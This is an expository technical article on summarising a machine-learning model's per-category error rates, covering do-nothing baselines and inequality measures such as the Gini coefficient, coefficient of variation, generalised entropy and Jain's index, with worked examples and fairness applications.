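# Measuring How Evenly a Model's Errors Spread Across Features, Subgroups and Tasks

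## What an error profile is and what its average hides

An error profile is a list of a machine-learning model's error rates, one for each kind of input, person or task on which someone has tested it. Developers usually reduce the list to its average because a single number is easy to publish and compare, and because most training methods work by lowering an average. The average measures how many mistakes the model makes overall, but not where they fall. Two models can have the same average even if one errs evenly across all its users and the other errs almost entirely on one group. A new version of a model may also improve on average while it stops working for some people.

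Economists have long used the Gini coefficient, the coefficient of variation and related measures to describe how unequally a population shares its income. These measures entered machine learning largely through work on fairness. *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (Speicher, Heidari and colleagues, 2018) used them to determine which of two unfair algorithms is more unfair. One difference between errors and incomes is that more error is worse.

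### Categories and profiles

A *category* is any unit over which one compares errors, such as an input feature, a subgroup of people, a class of object, a language or a task.

A model's errors can be uneven across features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained a small neural network that receives 100 numbers and must return each positive one unchanged and each negative one as zero, but has only 50 internal units. Under the usual training target, squared error, the network learns half of the inputs almost perfectly and ignores the other half.

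In speech recognition, subgroups can be speakers with different accents. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 speech recognisers from 2021 to 2025 on recordings of many varieties of English. It computed a word error rate (wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken) for each accent.

An airline's customer-service agent, for example, has to rebook flights, look up fares and refuse changes that the ticket does not allow. It may do one of these tasks well and another very badly.

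The *error profile* is the list of error rates or losses, with one entry per category. A loss is any number that grows as the output gets further from the right answer, and an error rate is one example. The *mean error* is the average of the entries, with each category weighted equally.

How much an error profile can reveal depends on its categories. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, tested a model that looks for enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. When they split the images by recorded attributes such as sex, age and camera angle, the model's accuracy across the groups ranged from 80% to 94%. When an algorithm grouped the same images using the model's predictions and image features from a separate, non-medical model, the range was 61% to 92%.

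Each entry is also an average, so gains and losses within it can cancel out. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, trained a language model on medical exam questions and then tested it on four unrelated tasks. Accuracy on those tasks rose by only 0.05 of a percentage point, but 3.56% of the items went from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) similarly distinguishes forgetting, which is the net of gains and losses, from regression, which counts only the losses and can occur when forgetting is zero.

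### A better model with a category missing

Take a model that sorts items in 20 categories, with 100 test items in each. The old version errs on 13% of the items in every category. The new version errs on 8% in 19 categories and on 90% in the last. The old mean is 13.0%. The new mean is

(19 × 8% + 90%) / 20 = 12.1%.

The new version is better on average but no longer works in one category. It makes 95 fewer mistakes across the other 19 categories and 77 more in that one, for a total of 18 fewer.

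Even if the new version got every item in the last category wrong, its mean error would be 12.6%, still below the old version's 13.0%. A 5-point improvement in each of 19 categories offsets an increase of up to 95 points in the twentieth, where the error rate could rise by only 87. With more categories, smaller improvements are enough: if there were 200, improvements of less than half a point in each of the other 199 would offset complete failure in one.

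Averaging over items, instead of over categories, can make the failure fainter still. Suppose the last category holds only 1% of the items. The new version's error over all items is then about 8.8%, and it looks like a triumph. Metzger and colleagues describe a case close to this. The developers of MMS, a Meta speech model for more than 1,000 languages, tested it on the whole of Common Voice, a large multilingual collection of recordings. Minority accents make up a small part of the English recordings and a smaller part of the total, so the average word error rate could not track them. When Metzger and colleagues tested MMS on English sentences from speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, its word error rate was 65 points higher than that of an earlier system, a version of OpenAI's Whisper. Setbacks for mainstream American English were considerably smaller. (The two systems come from different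 companies, so this shows what a user who switched to the newer one would have met. It doesn't isolate the effect of any one change in training.)

*Text Alone Predicts Which Classes a Segmentation Readout Keeps* (2026) concerns models that label each pixel of a picture as wall, lamp, river and so on. Each class's score is the overlap between the labelled area and the true area, as a percentage of the total area the two cover. The paper counts a class as collapsed when its score falls below 1%. On a test with 150 classes, training raised one model's average score from 15.0 to 20.8, but the number of collapsed classes also rose, from 12 to 39. In another run on the same test, 28 of the 51 classes that ended up collapsed had scored above 10 before training.

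Language models show a milder effect. In one run reported by Cho and colleagues, a model gained 9.7 points on the task it was learning, while its mean accuracy on four other tasks fell by 3.0 points. Accuracy fell by 19.6 points on one of the four, so it rose by about 2.5 points on average on the other three. *Beyond Learning* (2026) treats this as a common hazard of updating language models, in which performance drops on tasks that the old version handled reliably while overall benchmark scores improve.

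### The do-nothing baseline

Whether an error rate of 90% is a total failure depends on the category's *do-nothing baseline*, which is the error a model would make there if it ignored the input or always gave a default answer. Suppose that each item in the 20-category example has ten possible answers, all equally common. A program that always gave the first answer would be wrong 90% of the time, which is the same as the new version's error rate in the last category. An *abandoned category* is one whose error has risen to the do-nothing baseline or has stayed there. The definition therefore covers what a model never learned as well as what it learned and then lost, so it includes the half of its inputs that the network with 50 units never learned.

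The baseline for that network is the error it would make by outputting zero. An active positive input x is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the right output is x itself. Outputting zero therefore gives a squared error of x², which averages 1/3 over that range. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that the errors on the ignored inputs were close to 1/3.

In other cases, someone has to choose the default answer. *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) sets an uninformative reply for each task: an empty string for extracting a phrase, a random label for classification, and a confidence of 0.5 for telling human writing from machine writing. An agent that delivers nothing then gets the same score as one that answers without looking at the input.

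An agent that does nothing can still pass some of a benchmark's tasks. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examines a test of airline customer service in which some requests are impossible by design, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. Taking no action on these requests counts as success, so an agent that returned empty replies passed 38% of the tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o, a capable model of its day, passed 35%. From its 65% failure rate alone, a reader might conclude that it has roughly a third of the required skill, but the agent that did nothing failed less often, at 62%.

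Accuracy can hide the same problem in medicine. In one subgroup that Bissoto and colleagues found, the X-ray model was right 89% of the time, slightly above its 87% overall, but it caught only 10% of the patients with an enlarged heart. The 89% figure alone doesn't show that the model was less accurate there than a program that always answered "no". The published figures imply that about 8% of the images in this subgroup showed the condition, so such a program would have been right about 92% of the time.

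Weather forecasters have long used such baselines. *WeatherBench* (Rasp, Dueben and colleagues, 2020), which set up a test for machine-learning forecasts, says that a useful forecast has to beat two of them, the assumption that tomorrow will be like today and the average for that week of the year. It also gives figures for the European weather centre's operational model, five days ahead. The model's typical temperature error at about 1.5 km up was 2.03 degrees, against 3.50 for the weekly average, but its typical error for six-hour rainfall was 2.59 mm, against 2.32 for the weekly average. On this score, rain meets the definition of an abandoned category, even though the model is one of the best forecasting systems in the world. But *WeatherBench* warns that the rainfall records behind the test are of doubtful quality, and the choice of error score matters a great deal for something as patchy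 as rain. A category can do no better than its baseline because the model has learned nothing about it, or because the score does not measure what the model has learned.

### Three questions for one number

A list of 20 error rates is easy to read, but comparison becomes difficult with hundreds of candidate models and with categories that multiply when age is crossed with language and region. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) gives this difficulty as the reason for needing summary numbers. It distinguishes the base metric, which scores each group, from the meta-metric, which summarizes the whole list of scores. A *measure of spread* is a meta-metric that expresses how unequal the entries of a profile are.

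People tend to want more from an error profile than its average. They want to know how unequal the errors are, how large the error is in the worst category, and whether the model fails on some category altogether. These questions correspond roughly to three ideas of a just distribution in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023): equality, priority for the worst off, and a minimum that everyone should reach.

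Two more profiles show how the answers can differ. Suppose one model errs on 30% of the items in all 20 categories. It is worse than the old version in every category, but someone who cares only about equality has no reason to prefer the old version, because both are perfectly equal. Suppose another model errs on 2% of the items in 19 categories and 40% in the last. Its errors are very unequal, but its mean error is 3.9% and no category is lost, since 40% is far below the baseline of 90%. Someone who puts the worst-off category first will still prefer the model with 30% everywhere. Someone who only requires every category to stay well below its baseline will accept both models.

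Unequal errors do not prove that a model is at fault, either, because some categories are harder than others. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) argues that even a model that does as well as possible for every subgroup will not in general do equally well for all of them.

An error profile shows how unequal the errors are and how large the worst one is, but it can't show whether a category has been lost, because it doesn't include the do-nothing baseline. An error of 90% is no better than guessing when there are ten equally likely answers, so the category is lost, but it is much better than guessing when there are a thousand. Forecasters have mostly stopped looking for a single verdict. In *WeatherBench 2*, Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues (2023) say that no set of metrics will ever fully describe a good forecast, and they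 note that updates to the European centre's model usually improve most of its scores slightly, though not all.

### Two senses of "different loss scales"

Researchers often choose a measure of spread because it copes with losses on different scales. The phrase covers two separate problems.

The first arises when comparing models. Suppose one model errs on 2% of the items in one category and 6% in another, and a second model errs on 20% and 60%. The two are equally uneven in proportion, since each errs three times as often in one category as in the other, but the gap is 4 percentage points for the first model and 40 for the second. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim faced this when they compared networks whose average losses differed greatly, and they chose the coefficient of variation because it depends only on proportions.

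The second problem arises within a single profile when its entries are in different units. The weather profile has one error in degrees, one in millimetres of rain, and one for the pressure field, which meteorologists express in metres squared per second squared. The operational model's five-day error for the pressure field was 334. Averaging that with the other two errors, 2.03 and 2.59, gives a meaningless number dominated by the pressure field. Dividing the pressure error by the strength of gravity, as meteorologists also do, turns it into 34 metres. Any measure of spread computed from the three raw numbers would then change, even though the forecast is the same. Using proportions does not fix this, because changing the units of one entry rescales only that entry.

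### Kinds of evidence

Algebra shows how a measure responds to any given error profile, but not which profiles occur in practice. Simulation also shows the effect of chance. The researcher fixes the true error rates, draws small samples and sees how far the measure strays. Lum and colleagues found in this way that common measures exaggerate the differences between groups, especially when some of the groups are small. Small networks with known features let researchers check every category against its baseline, but they don't resemble deployed models. Experiments that compress or retrain larger models are closer to practice, and they let researchers compare errors before and after the change. Audits of working systems involve real faces and patients, but an auditor can usually see only the categories that someone has labeled. With general-purpose AI, even the list of categories is open to dispute,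 and a capability profile depends heavily on which tasks its makers included.

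## The measures of spread and what a change of scale does to them

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the entries of an error profile with n categories, and let μ be their mean. The test case is the new version in the 20-category example, which has nineteen entries of 0.08 and one of 0.90, so n is 20 and μ is 0.121. The old version, with 0.13 in every category, is perfectly even, so every measure of spread gives 0 for it, except two that give 1 for perfect equality.

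### The worst category and its distance from the best

The *worst-group error* is the largest entry, here 0.90. It measures how high the error gets but not how much it differs between categories, since a model that errs on 90% of the items in every category has the same worst-group error. In *From Efficiency to Equity*, Gowaikar, Mushkani and colleagues (2024) studied how well models predict individual people's tastes in jokes and public spaces. They defend the worst-group error by citing the philosopher John Rawls, who held that we should judge a society by how its worst-off members fare.

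The *worst-group gap* is the largest entry minus the smallest, or 0.90 − 0.08 = 0.82. Lum and colleagues point out that some authors subtract the average instead, which gives 0.779. The *max/min ratio* is the largest entry divided by the smallest, or 11.25. It is undefined if the model makes no errors in some category, because the smallest entry is then zero.

The worst-group error, the gap and the ratio do not depend on the 18 categories in between. If nine of them rose from 8% to 50%, all three measures would stay the same. The version of the gap that subtracts the average would fall from 0.779 to 0.59, because the average would rise to 0.31.

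### The standard deviation and the coefficient of variation

The *standard deviation* uses every entry:

σ = √[ (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − μ)² ]

The standard deviation σ is roughly the typical distance between a category's error and the mean μ, though squaring gives large distances more weight. For the new version it is 0.179. The *coefficient of variation* (CV) is σ/μ, or 1.48, so the typical distance is about one and a half times the average error. Many statistics programs divide by n − 1 instead of n, which gives a standard deviation of 0.183 and a CV of 1.52.

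### The Gini coefficient

The *Gini coefficient* compares every category with every other:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²μ)

The Gini coefficient is the average difference between the errors of two categories drawn at random, possibly the same one twice, divided by twice the mean error. For the new version, 38 of the 400 possible draws pair the bad category with a good one. The average difference is therefore 38 × 0.82 / 400 = 0.0779, and dividing by twice the mean, 0.242, gives 0.322.

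Economists also read the Gini coefficient off a graph, the *Lorenz curve*. With the categories ordered from lowest error to highest, the curve shows the share of the total error that the first 10% of them account for, then the first 20%, and so on. If all the errors are equal, the curve is a straight diagonal. For the new version it falls below the diagonal, because the best 95% of the categories account for only 63% of the error. The Gini coefficient is twice the area between the diagonal and the curve.

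The coefficient is highest when one category has all the errors, but even then it doesn't quite reach 1. Ostasiewicz (2017), in *Comparing Some Properties of Leftist and Rightist Measures of Inequality*, gives the maximum as (n − 1)/n, which is 0.95 for 20 categories and only 0.5 for two. Multiplying by n/(n − 1) brings the maximum up to 1, and turns the new version's 0.322 into 0.339. Economists use the same factor for another purpose. According to De Nicolò, Ferrante and Pacei (2021), in *Mind the Income Gap*, the plain formula tends to understate inequality in small samples, and several earlier authors corrected it this way. With few categories the factor is large, so it's worth checking which form a paper uses. (A Gini-based measure in face recognition testing uses the corrected one.)

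### Generalised entropy, Theil and Atkinson

The *generalised entropy index* is a family of measures with a parameter α:

GE(α) = [1 / (nα(α − 1))] Σ [ (xᵢ/μ)^α − 1 ]

It expresses each error as a multiple of the mean, raises it to a power, and averages how far the results are from 1. At α = 0 and α = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so economists use the values it approaches there:

GE(1) = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ/μ) ln(xᵢ/μ), the *Theil index*

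GE(0) = (1/n) Σ ln(μ/xᵢ), the *mean log deviation*

The new version's values are 0.293 for α = 0, 0.486 for α = 1 and 1.09 for α = 2.

A larger α gives more weight to the largest values in the profile. In a list of errors, unlike a list of incomes, these belong to the people the model serves worst. Gowaikar and colleagues put errors into the formula, so high values of α are the ones sensitive to users with low accuracy, but they describe low values that way.

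The *Atkinson index* compares the ordinary mean with a different kind of average, one that gives more weight to small entries. Its parameter ε is positive:

A(ε) = 1 − (1/μ) [ (1/n) Σ xᵢ^(1−ε) ]^(1/(1−ε))

At ε = 1 the index uses the geometric mean as its average, and its value for the new version is 0.254. For incomes, the index can be read as the share of total income that a society could give up without losing welfare if it divided the rest equally. This reading doesn't carry over to errors, because having more errors doesn't make anyone better off.

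Another problem with using the Atkinson index on errors is that it depends more on the bottom of the profile as ε grows. In the limit it becomes 1 − min/μ, which involves only the mean and the category with the fewest errors. De Nicolò and colleagues give a formula that turns GE(1 − ε) into A(ε), so the two always rank profiles in the same order. Since ε is positive, the Atkinson family corresponds only to values of α below 1, and someone worried about very large errors would want values above 1. Just one error-free category among the 20 would also have raised A(1) to its maximum of 1 and made the mean log deviation infinite.

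### One quantity under several names

Some of these measures are the same thing in different units. Setting α = 2 in the entropy formula gives

GE(2) = ½ [ (mean of xᵢ²)/μ² − 1 ] = ½ σ²/μ² = CV²/2,

because the mean of the squares is μ² + σ². For the new version, 1.477²/2 is 1.09, as above.

Network engineers know the same quantity as Jain's fairness index. *A Quantitative Measure of Fairness and Discrimination for Resource Allocation* (Jain, Chiu and Hawe, 1984) defines it as the square of the sum of the entries divided by n times the sum of their squares, and shows that it equals 1/(1 + CV²). Unlike the other measures, it is higher when the entries are more equal, and it reaches 1 at perfect equality. It also has an interpretation that the CV lacks, because it equals k/n when k out of n users share everything equally and the rest get nothing. The new version scores 0.314, and 0.314 × 20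 is about 6.3, so its errors are as concentrated as if they all fell evenly on about six of the 20 categories.

*Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective* (Sheng, Zhang and Diao, 2025) proposes replacing the worst-group gap with the PQ index, which equals 1 − 1/√(1 + CV²) with the parameters the paper mostly uses. Part of a theorem in the paper states that this index can never exceed the Gini coefficient, but the new version is a counterexample, with a PQ index of 0.44 and a Gini coefficient of 0.32.

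Two measures that always rise and fall together rank models in the same order, so reporting both adds nothing. *Fairboard* (2026), a framework for checking whether medical models work equally well for all patients, lists seven inequality metrics. Two of them, CV/(1 + CV) and GE(2), both rise with CV, so the seven metrics give at most six different rankings.

Authors also confuse the CV with its square. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) uses GE(2) and describes it as half the coefficient of variation, when it is half the square. For the new version, half the CV is 0.74 and half its square is 1.09. Jain and colleagues once give the CV as the variance divided by the mean, though they define it correctly later in the paper. In their example, three users receive 1, 3 and 5 dollars. The variance divided by the mean is 1.33 in dollars and 133 in pennies,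 while the CV is 0.67 in both.

### Testing the properties

Speicher and colleagues list the properties that economists usually ask of an inequality measure, and argue that measures of unfairness should have them too.

Swapping the labels on two categories should not change a measure of spread, and it changes none of the measures above. The drawback is that a model gets the same score whether the category it fails on is a language with ten thousand speakers or one with a hundred million.

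*Replication.* Suppose a tester lists every category twice, making 40 instead of 20. The errors are no more unequal than before, and none of the measures changes as long as its formula divides by n. The corrected versions do change. The corrected Gini coefficient drops from 0.339 to 0.330, and the standard deviation computed with n − 1 drops from 0.183 to 0.181.

A transfer of error from a worse category to a better one should always reduce measured inequality, as long as it doesn't reverse their order. Suppose four categories have errors of 10%, 30%, 50% and 70%, and ten points move from the third to the second, so that both have 40%. The transfer leaves the gap at 60 points, the worst error at 70% and the ratio at 7, but it lowers the CV from 0.56 to 0.53 and the Gini coefficient from 0.31 to 0.28.

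Even a measure that uses every entry can fail this test. One example is the mean relative deviation, which is the average distance from the mean divided by the mean. *The Welfare Approach to Measuring Inequality* (Schwartz and Winship, 1980) shows that it does not change when the transfer is between two entries on the same side of the mean.

If a tester reports errors per ten items instead of per item, every entry becomes ten times as large. The new version's nineteen entries of 0.08 become 0.8, and its one entry of 0.9 becomes 9.0. A relative measure of spread stays the same.

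A translation instead adds the same amount to every error. If the test becomes harder and every error rises by 0.05, to 0.13 in nineteen categories and 0.95 in the last, an absolute measure stays the same.

*Decomposition.* If the categories fall into groups, it helps if the total inequality splits exactly into a part within the groups and a part between them.

The table gives the new version's value on each measure, the value after each of the two changes, and the results for transfers and decomposition.

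| Measure | New version | Every error × 10 | Every error + 0.05 | Every transfer lowers it | Splits into within and between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group error | 0.90 | 9.0 | 0.95 | no | no |
| Worst-group gap | 0.82 | 8.2 | 0.82 | no | no |
| Max/min ratio | 11.25 | 11.25 | 7.31 | no | no |
| Standard deviation | 0.179 | 1.79 | 0.179 | yes | its square does |
| CV | 1.48 | 1.48 | 1.05 | yes | its square does |
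| Gini, uncorrected | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.228 | yes | no |
| Gini, corrected | 0.339 | 0.339 | 0.240 | yes | no |
| GE(2) | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0.546 | yes | yes |
| Theil | 0.486 | 0.486 | 0.278 | yes | yes |
| Atkinson, ε = 1 | 0.254 | 0.254 | 0.160 | yes | no |
| Jain's index | 0.314 | 0.314 | 0.478 | raises it | no |

### Relative or absolute

Restating errors in a unit one-tenth the size makes both the gap and the standard deviation ten times larger. It doesn't change which model has the larger standard deviation, as long as the tester restates every model's errors in the same unit. A World Bank handbook, *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, calls this property unit consistency. It is weaker than requiring the measure itself to stay the same when the unit changes.

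The difficulty comes when the models really do have errors of different sizes. The model that errs on 2% of the items in 19 categories and 40% in the last is better than the new version in every category. Its gap is 0.38 against the new version's 0.82, and its standard deviation is 0.083 against 0.179, so it is less than half as unequal by either absolute measure. But it is more unequal by the relative measures, with a CV of 2.12 against 1.48 and a Gini coefficient of 0.46 against 0.32. Its error in the worst category is 20 times its error in the others, compared with about 11 times for the new version.

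Neither answer is a mistake. Economists have had the same argument over incomes, and Ostasiewicz recounts an example from the French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm. After the general strike of 1968, an agreement raised all pay by 13%. Many of the lower-paid workers felt cheated because the differences in francs had grown, even though the ratios between wages had not changed. Kolm called relative measures "rightist" and absolute ones "leftist".

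Whether to measure the spread of errors in absolute or relative terms depends on the question. An absolute measure shows how many extra failures the users of the worst category suffer, while a relative one is better for checking whether two networks distribute their errors in the same pattern when one has had far more training.

A measure of spread wouldn't be much use if it were unaffected both by subtracting the same amount from every error and by dividing every error by the same amount. For any two categories with unequal errors, subtracting the smaller error from both and then dividing both by the difference gives 0 and 1. The measure would therefore have the same value for errors of 2% and 3% as for errors of 2% and 90%.

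Dividing by the mean has another drawback, which Cowell and Flachaire (2018) illustrate in *Inequality Measurement and the Rich* with seven incomes, read here as error percentages: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10. The mean is 4.9, so the category with 5 is already slightly worse than average. If it rises to 7, it moves further above the mean, yet the Gini coefficient falls from 0.361 to 0.357, the Theil index from 0.216 to 0.214, and the CV from 0.66 to 0.64. They fall because the mean grows by a larger proportion than the differences do. The standard deviation, which isn't divided by the mean, rises from 3.18 to 3.27. Cowell and Flachaire prove that the mean log deviation is the only relative measure that satisfies the transfer principle and always rises when an above-average value increases. However, it becomes infinite if any category has no errors.

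### Why the Gini coefficient and the CV can disagree

The Gini coefficient and the CV pass and fail the same tests, apart from decomposition, and they can still put two models in opposite orders. Here are two models with five categories each and a mean error of 20%:

- Model A errs on 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% and 60%. Its CV is 1.00 and its Gini coefficient is 0.40.
- Model B errs on 6%, 6%, 6%, 41% and 41%. Its CV is 0.86 and its Gini coefficient is 0.42.

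Model A is more unequal by the CV and model B by the Gini coefficient.

Schwartz and Winship explain the disagreement by working out how much each measure falls after a small transfer from a larger entry to a smaller one. For the CV, the fall is proportional to the difference between the two entries. For the Gini coefficient, it depends on how many places apart they are in the ranking, regardless of the difference in size.

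A profile of 10%, 12%, 14%, 16% and 60% shows how much these rules can differ. Moving one point of error from the 60% category to the 16% category, its neighbour in the ranking, lowers the CV from 0.844 to 0.823 but the Gini coefficient only from 0.371 to 0.368. Moving one point instead from the 16% category to the 10% category, three places away, lowers the CV only to 0.842 but the Gini coefficient to 0.361. One category far above the rest therefore dominates the CV, while the Gini coefficient gives a good deal of weight to small differences among the others.

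Measures of spread can also give different rankings on real data. Schwartz and Winship compared income figures for 12 countries from around 1950. In India the richest 5% received 33.5% of all income, against 22.3% in Barbados, but the poorest fifth also received more in India, with 7.8% against 3.6%. The CV was much higher for India (1.36 against 0.98), while the Gini coefficient was slightly higher for Barbados (0.454 against 0.451). The two measures gave different rankings for ten of the 66 possible pairs of countries.

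Measures that satisfy the transfer, replication and scale properties can rank two distributions differently only when their Lorenz curves cross. The curves crossed for 50 of the 66 pairs, and the economist Anthony Atkinson showed that whenever they cross, at least two of these measures give opposite rankings. For error profiles, then, it makes sense to draw the two curves before arguing about which measure to trust.

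### Splitting the total into parts

Decomposition narrows the field sharply. Shorrocks (1980), in *The Class of Additively Decomposable Inequality Measures*, worked out every relative measure that splits into a within-group and a between-group part, under fairly weak conditions. They form a single family with one parameter, the generalised entropy indices, which includes the squared CV and both of Theil's formulas. (Speicher and colleagues, citing this result, leave out the condition that the measure must decompose. Without it the claim is false, since the Atkinson index is also smooth and unaffected by scale and replication.)

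For groups g with n_g members and mean μ_g, the split is

GE(α) = Σ (n_g/n)(μ_g/μ)^α GE(α) within g + GE(α) between groups,

where the between-group part is the inequality that would remain if every member of a group had the group's mean.

Suppose the 20 categories are languages in two families of ten, and the abandoned one belongs to the second. The first family has a mean error of 0.08 and no inequality. The second has a mean error of 0.162. The Theil index of 0.486 then splits into 0.059 between the families and 0.428 within the second family, so about 12% of the inequality is between families. With α = 0 the share is 21%, and with α = 2 it is 5%. Because the share depends on α even when the errors and groups stay the same, a statement such as "only 5% of the inequality is between groups" means little unless the author gives α.

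Part of the reason is that the weights on the within-group terms add up to 1 only when α is 0 or 1, as Jin, Gim and colleagues (2023) note in *A Fair Empirical Risk Minimization with Generalized Entropy*. With α = 2, the weights in the language example add up to 1.11.

The Gini coefficient doesn't split in this way, except in special cases. It also lacks a weaker property that *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* calls subgroup consistency, which means that total inequality rises if inequality rises within one group and nothing else changes. The Gini coefficient can fall in that case. The Atkinson index doesn't split exactly either, but it is subgroup consistent.

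### Inequality between people and inequality between groups

Speicher and colleagues were drawn to these indices mainly because they can be decomposed. They wanted to measure unfairness to individuals and to groups on one scale, whereas earlier research on fairness had mostly set conditions that an algorithm either met or failed.

An inequality index needs something that people receive in unequal amounts, so they defined a *benefit*. For a yes-or-no decision such as a loan, it is

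b = prediction − truth + 1,

where 1 stands for "yes" and 0 for "no". A person who gets the decision they deserve has a benefit of 1, a person who gets a loan undeservedly has 2, and a person whom the algorithm wrongly refuses has 0. Speicher and colleagues then computed GE(2) over everyone's benefits.

In their illustration, two classifiers judge the same ten people. One makes four mistakes, two in each direction, and its index is 0.2. The other makes six, three in each direction, and its index is 0.3. In both cases the index is half the error rate. When wrong acceptances and wrong refusals balance, the average benefit is 1 and each mistake lies 1 away from it, so the variance of the benefits equals the error rate, and the index is half that variance. The index differs from half the error rate only when there are more mistakes in one direction than the other.

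They then applied the split to real data, including records of 5,786 criminal defendants, where the task was to predict who would reoffend within two years. They grouped the defendants by race and gender, and varied how many the classifier would label low-risk. For one standard classifier, the total unfairness reached almost 0.6, while the between-group part never exceeded about 0.01. They explain that this is because there are few groups and many individuals. Crossing one set of groups with another, such as race with age, either increases the between-group part or leaves it unchanged, and if every person were a separate group, it would equal the total.

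Speicher and colleagues used this to warn about methods that only try to make groups equal. They tested one that reduces differences in false negative rates between white and non-white defendants, and tightened it step by step. As between-group unfairness shrank, unfairness among white defendants rose almost continuously, and total unfairness also rose over part of the range.

Unlike a worst-group gap, the between-group part also depends on group sizes. In another of their examples, a classifier has false positive rates of 80% for a group with 70% of the relevant people and 60% for a group with the other 30%. Swapping the two rates leaves the gap at 20 points but lowers the index from 0.06 to 0.04.

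Lum and colleagues report that two toolkits for checking fairness, IBM's AI Fairness 360 and LinkedIn's LiFT, include generalised entropy, while Microsoft's Fairlearn uses the largest and smallest group values. They are less convinced by inequality indices computed over individuals without reference to groups, which they say "address a different problem". Differences between demographic groups matter in their own right, even when they are a small part of the total inequality.

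An extreme case supports them. Suppose an algorithm judges 1,000 people in ten equal groups and makes 100 mistakes, 50 in each direction. The index over individuals is 0.05 whether each group has ten of the mistakes or one group has all 100, because it does not depend on who the people are. With the benefit function above, even the between-group part can be the same in both cases. If one group has all the mistakes, half its members have a benefit of 2 and half have 0, so its average is 1, the same as in the other nine groups, and the between-group part is zero. Speicher and colleagues also give a benefit function for comparing accuracy, which is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a mistake. With that function, the group with all the mistakes averages 0 and the others average 1, so all of the inequality is between groups.

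## Scores with limits and losses in different units

Developers report some results as accuracies and others as error rates, mostly out of habit. The two contain the same information, but a relative measure of spread, such as the CV, can rank models in opposite orders depending on which is used. Suppose model A errs on 2% of the items in one group and 4% in another, and model B errs on 10% and 18%. The CV of the error rates is 0.33 for A and 0.29 for B, so A is more unequal. The accuracies are 98% and 96% for A, and 90% and 82% for B, which gives a CV of 0.010 for A and 0.047 for B, so B is more unequal by this measure.

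The standard deviation is 1 point for A and 4 points for B whether the entries are errors or accuracies, because subtracting every entry from 100% doesn't change the distances between them. The CV's ranking of A and B reverses because the CV divides the standard deviation by the mean, and A's mean error is 3% while its mean accuracy is 97%. The Gini coefficient's ranking reverses for the same reason. Scale invariance doesn't prevent this, because converting errors to accuracies subtracts them from 100% rather than rescaling them.

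### Attainment and shortfall

Health economists have argued about this problem for more than twenty years. They call the health people have an *attainment* and the health they lack a *shortfall*. In these terms, accuracy is an attainment and error is a shortfall. Contoyannis, Hurley and Walli-Attaei (2022), in *When the technical is also normative*, give an example of five people with life expectancies of 59 to 92 years. They use the concentration index, a version of the Gini coefficient that ranks people by income. Its size is 0.095 for life expectancy but 0.152 for the shortfall from 120 years. They also reviewed 44 studies that used such indices. Forty had a health measure with limits at both ends, and only two of those reported their results against the range the limits allowed.

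Lambert and Zheng (2011), in *On the consistent measurement of attainment and shortfall inequality*, proposed that a measure should rank populations the same way on attainments as on shortfalls, and found that relative measures fail this requirement. Permanyer, Seth and Yalonetzky (2025), in *Inequality Measurement for Bounded Variables*, prove that only a measure that gives the same value for attainments and shortfalls can meet it. Otherwise, rankings can reverse. If a measure is higher for one model's error rates than for its accuracies, and a second model's error rates equal the first model's accuracies, then the first model is more unequal than the second on error rates but less unequal on accuracies.

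Other economists doubt that the two rankings need to agree. Allanson and Petrie (2012), in *On the Choice of Health Inequality Measure for the Longitudinal Analysis*, argue that relative measures of attainment and of shortfall reflect different views of how a society should share an improvement, and that either can be defensible. Suppose model B improves by five points in each group, to errors of 5% and 13%. The standard deviation stays at 4 points and the CV of accuracy falls slightly, from 0.047 to 0.044, but the CV of error rises from 0.29 to 0.44. To keep the CV of error at 0.29, both error rates would have to fall by the same proportion, for example to 5% and 9%, a gain of nine points for the worse group and five for the better one.

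Kolm's "rightist" label for relative measures therefore doesn't carry over to errors. Allanson and Petrie classify a relative measure of shortfall as "extreme leftist", because it rises even when everyone gains the same amount.

In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Health Inequality Measurements*, Kjellsson, Gerdtham and Petrie (2015) warn that a researcher choosing between absolute, attainment-relative and shortfall-relative measures can easily pick the one that supports a conclusion already reached. Similarly, someone selling model A could report the CV of accuracy because it favors A, while someone selling model B could report the CV of error for the same reason.

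### Remedies that treat both sides alike

The simplest remedy is an absolute measure such as the standard deviation, but it has less room to vary when the mean is close to a limit. With two groups and a mean error of 3%, the standard deviation cannot exceed 3 percentage points, so a very accurate model will look fairly equal however its errors are split between the groups.

Another remedy is to build an index from both the errors and the accuracies. The arithmetic mean of the two CVs is 0.172 for A and 0.166 for B, which makes A slightly more unequal. Their geometric mean is 0.059 for A and 0.115 for B, which makes B about twice as unequal. Both means treat errors and accuracies alike, but they rank the models in opposite orders.

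In the letter *Re: Lies, Damned Lies, and Health Inequality Measurements*, Popham recommends considering the odds ratio, which divides one group's odds by the other's. The odds of an error are the error rate divided by the accuracy. Popham reworked an example from Kjellsson and colleagues in which two groups gain the same number of years of life. The ratio of years lived falls from 1.5 to 1.22, while the ratio of years lost rises from 1.14 to 1.22. The odds ratio falls from 1.71 to 1.49 whether it is calculated for years lived or years lost. Popham cautions that the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the risks only for rare events, and that the odds ratio for a whole population can differ from the one within its subgroups even when all the subgroups share the same value. The odds ratio also compares only two groups at a time.

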